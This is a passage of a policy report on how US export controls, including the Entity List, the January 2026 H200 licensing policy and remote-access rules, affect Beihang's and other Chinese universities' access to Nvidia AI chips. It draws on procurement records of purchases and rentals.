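The second layer, the Entity List, restricts Beihang's access even to ordinary chips and computers if they are subject to the EAR. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a June 2026 procurement notice from another listed body, the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, for Nvidia graphics cards and an Nvidia desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark. An ordinary Chinese firm can buy a DGX Spark, which Nvidia advertises on its Chinese website, but a supplier needs a licence to sell one to the Jinan centre or Beihang. A laptop assembled in China might not require a licence, since it can contain too little controlled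 American technology for the EAR to apply.

### Why the H200 policy leaves out listed universities

In January 2026 BIS relaxed the first layer, the controls on chip exports to China, for Nvidia's H200, which is much faster than the A800. President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Suppliers still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial.

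The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment. For each chip model, the combined processing performance shipped to China and Macau may be at most half of what American customers have received.

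The exporter must also certify that no party listed under section 744.11 of the EAR is involved in the transaction. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that this excludes Northwestern Polytechnical University, because its entry cites that section. Beihang's entry cites it too, so an application to supply Beihang still faces a presumption of denial. An application to resell an H200 from one Chinese owner to another faces the same presumption, because the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States.

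BIS also tried to stop listed bodies from using the licensed chips over the internet. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under this policy must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places. The cloud company may not give a listed body remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. Read literally, the ban on sharing algorithms means that a cloud company that trained a chatbot on licensed H200s could not let Beihang's staff use it online, though BIS would find this very hard to check.

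Few licensed chips seem to have reached China so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Most of the chips the two companies were allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

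The US has approved far more AI chips for China than have been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House committee in November, of licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The case-by-case policy was still in force in mid-November 2026.

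### What the procurement records contain

Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026, in which universities and research institutions bought restricted Nvidia chips or rented computers containing them. The main purchases of separate chips were these:

| Buyer | Chips | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang | Four A800s, April | 489,000 | 122,250 |
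| Northwestern Polytechnical | Two H200s, October | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s, September | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | Six A100s, January | 484,800 | 80,800 |

At the exchange rate Baptista used, Beihang paid about $17,000 for each A800. That is 40 to 50 per cent more than the other two buyers paid for each A100, although the A800 is the same chip with slower links. Dealers may be charging Beihang extra because it is listed, but the prices may also differ because both chips come in versions with different amounts of memory and a contract price can include installation or a warranty.

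Four A800s are enough to run an existing AI model or adapt a fairly small one, but far too few to train a large model from scratch. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Four H800s would need about 80 years to do that work, and A800s are slower.

The records don't show where the chips came from, and most of the suppliers are little known. The notice for Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s lists a supplier and a price but, as EconoTimes observes, does not confirm delivery. Delivery is likely, though not proven, because Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. The universities did not answer Reuters' questions.

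It is also unclear how many purchases go unrecorded. Universities may not publish small or sensitive purchases, and chips bought by a partner company would not appear under the university's name. The four A800s are therefore a minimum for Beihang in 2026, and nobody can work out its total stock from them.

Reuters has reported two ways restricted chips reach Chinese institutions. Chinese resellers supply some inside servers made by companies such as Dell and Super Micro. Others come through an underground market that gets them from stocks abroad and middlemen in third countries.

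### Renting chips instead of buying them

Universities can rent access to advanced chips instead of buying them. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two contracts, each for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. The contracts cost 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, each roughly the price of one H200.

Seven months of continuous use on eight chips comes to about 41,000 chip-hours, at about 11 yuan each. That is close to the 10 yuan per chip-hour at which the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences was offered H800s, according to another record Baptista found. Northwestern Polytechnical also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s, and an institute there paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

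The cybersecurity school wanted its H200s for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The two servers provide about 3 per cent of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, which is little for building a large model but a lot for adapting one. Baptista mentions no such rental by Beihang, though the same suppliers could presumably serve it.

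Renting time on a chip in a distant server does not in itself count as an export of the chip, because the customer receives neither the chip nor its design. Beihang's listing therefore does little to stop the university from renting a computer that is already lawfully in place.

Congress has tried to change this. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House has passed it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said China was "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

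BIS acted in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, does not classify remote use itself as an export.

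It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the new licences (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

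BIS (2026) described the target as remote computing through data centres in third countries. That would matter to Beihang if its rented servers were in a country such as Malaysia, but much less if they were in China, where suppliers already needed a licence to bring in the chips. The records Baptista reviewed contain little information about where the servers are.

### AI models, American services and conferences

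Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The exclusion for published software generally covers such models, so Beihang can use American ones on the same terms as anyone else. Using a Chinese model may not involve an American supplier at all.

Beihang has used DeepSeek's model for military research. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the university had applied for a patent on using it to help drone swarms make decisions when targeting small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The application does not show that the method works well or that the armed forces have adopted it. Even a few chips can matter for this kind of research, because a laboratory needs far less computing power to run or adapt a large model than to train one.

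Most leading American models are not open-weight, and their makers restrict access to them. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China and began blocking software developers there from its models in July 2024. Anthropic also excludes China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by entities in China. These company policies are unrelated to Beihang's listing and apply equally to unlisted universities in Beijing. Individual users can sometimes get around the blocks by disguising their location.

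Academic organisations have occasionally gone further than the law required. In May 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred employees of Huawei, which is on the Entity List, from reviewing papers, but reversed the decision within days. A similar dispute arose in March 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, whose submission rules referred authors to a broad set of US lists that included the Entity List. After protests from Chinese researchers and academic bodies, the organisers called this a mistake and limited the rule to the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list. Under the corrected rule, being on the Entity List did not in itself bar Beihang's researchers from submitting papers.

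### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei's Ascend series is the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Beihang can buy Ascend chips without an American company's cooperation, but US rules may still apply. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate General Prohibition Ten, because they were probably designed or made with American technology in breach of the EAR. The warning probably has little effect on Beihang, which is already listed and can buy and use the chips within China.

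Software is the practical obstacle to switching to Ascend chips, because researchers have written much of their AI code for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and must adapt and test it before it runs well on them. Teachers face the same kind of work when they replace MATLAB. James judged in August 2026 that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market and that the H200 had arrived too late. Two months later, however, Northwestern Polytechnical paid 437,350 yuan apiece for H200s, so at least some university researchers still thought Nvidia's chips were worth the price and the trouble.

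### The dispute over chip sales

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling chips to China preserves American technological leadership and keeps Chinese customers reliant on American products. Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar case for the January policy, predicting that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

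Many lawmakers in both parties argue that the chips could speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. They want Congress to be able to review licences and the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Their case grew stronger in November, when Huang resigned after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia have announced investigations.

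The procurement records support the lawmakers on one point: the controls clearly don't block all sales, since universities with close military ties can buy restricted chips openly enough to publish the price. The January policy is harder to blame. Northwestern Polytechnical awarded its contracts for H200 servers the month the policy began, and Kessler still described exports as minimal in July, so the chips in those servers were almost certainly not exported under that policy.

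Larger licensed sales could still let more chips reach listed universities. With hundreds of thousands of H200s in China, BIS would depend on Chinese buyers to keep them away from those universities, and dealers would have more chips to resell. Nvidia's argument about reliance is also weaker for a customer like Beihang, because the university's dependence on American chips gives Washington some leverage only if Washington can cut off the supply.

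Tracking would help most with new chips. Location reporting could reveal that an H200 licensed for a company in Shanghai had moved to a campus in Xi'an, unless the owner disabled the tracking. Tracking would do little about older chips built without such a system, including the A800s that Beihang bought in April.
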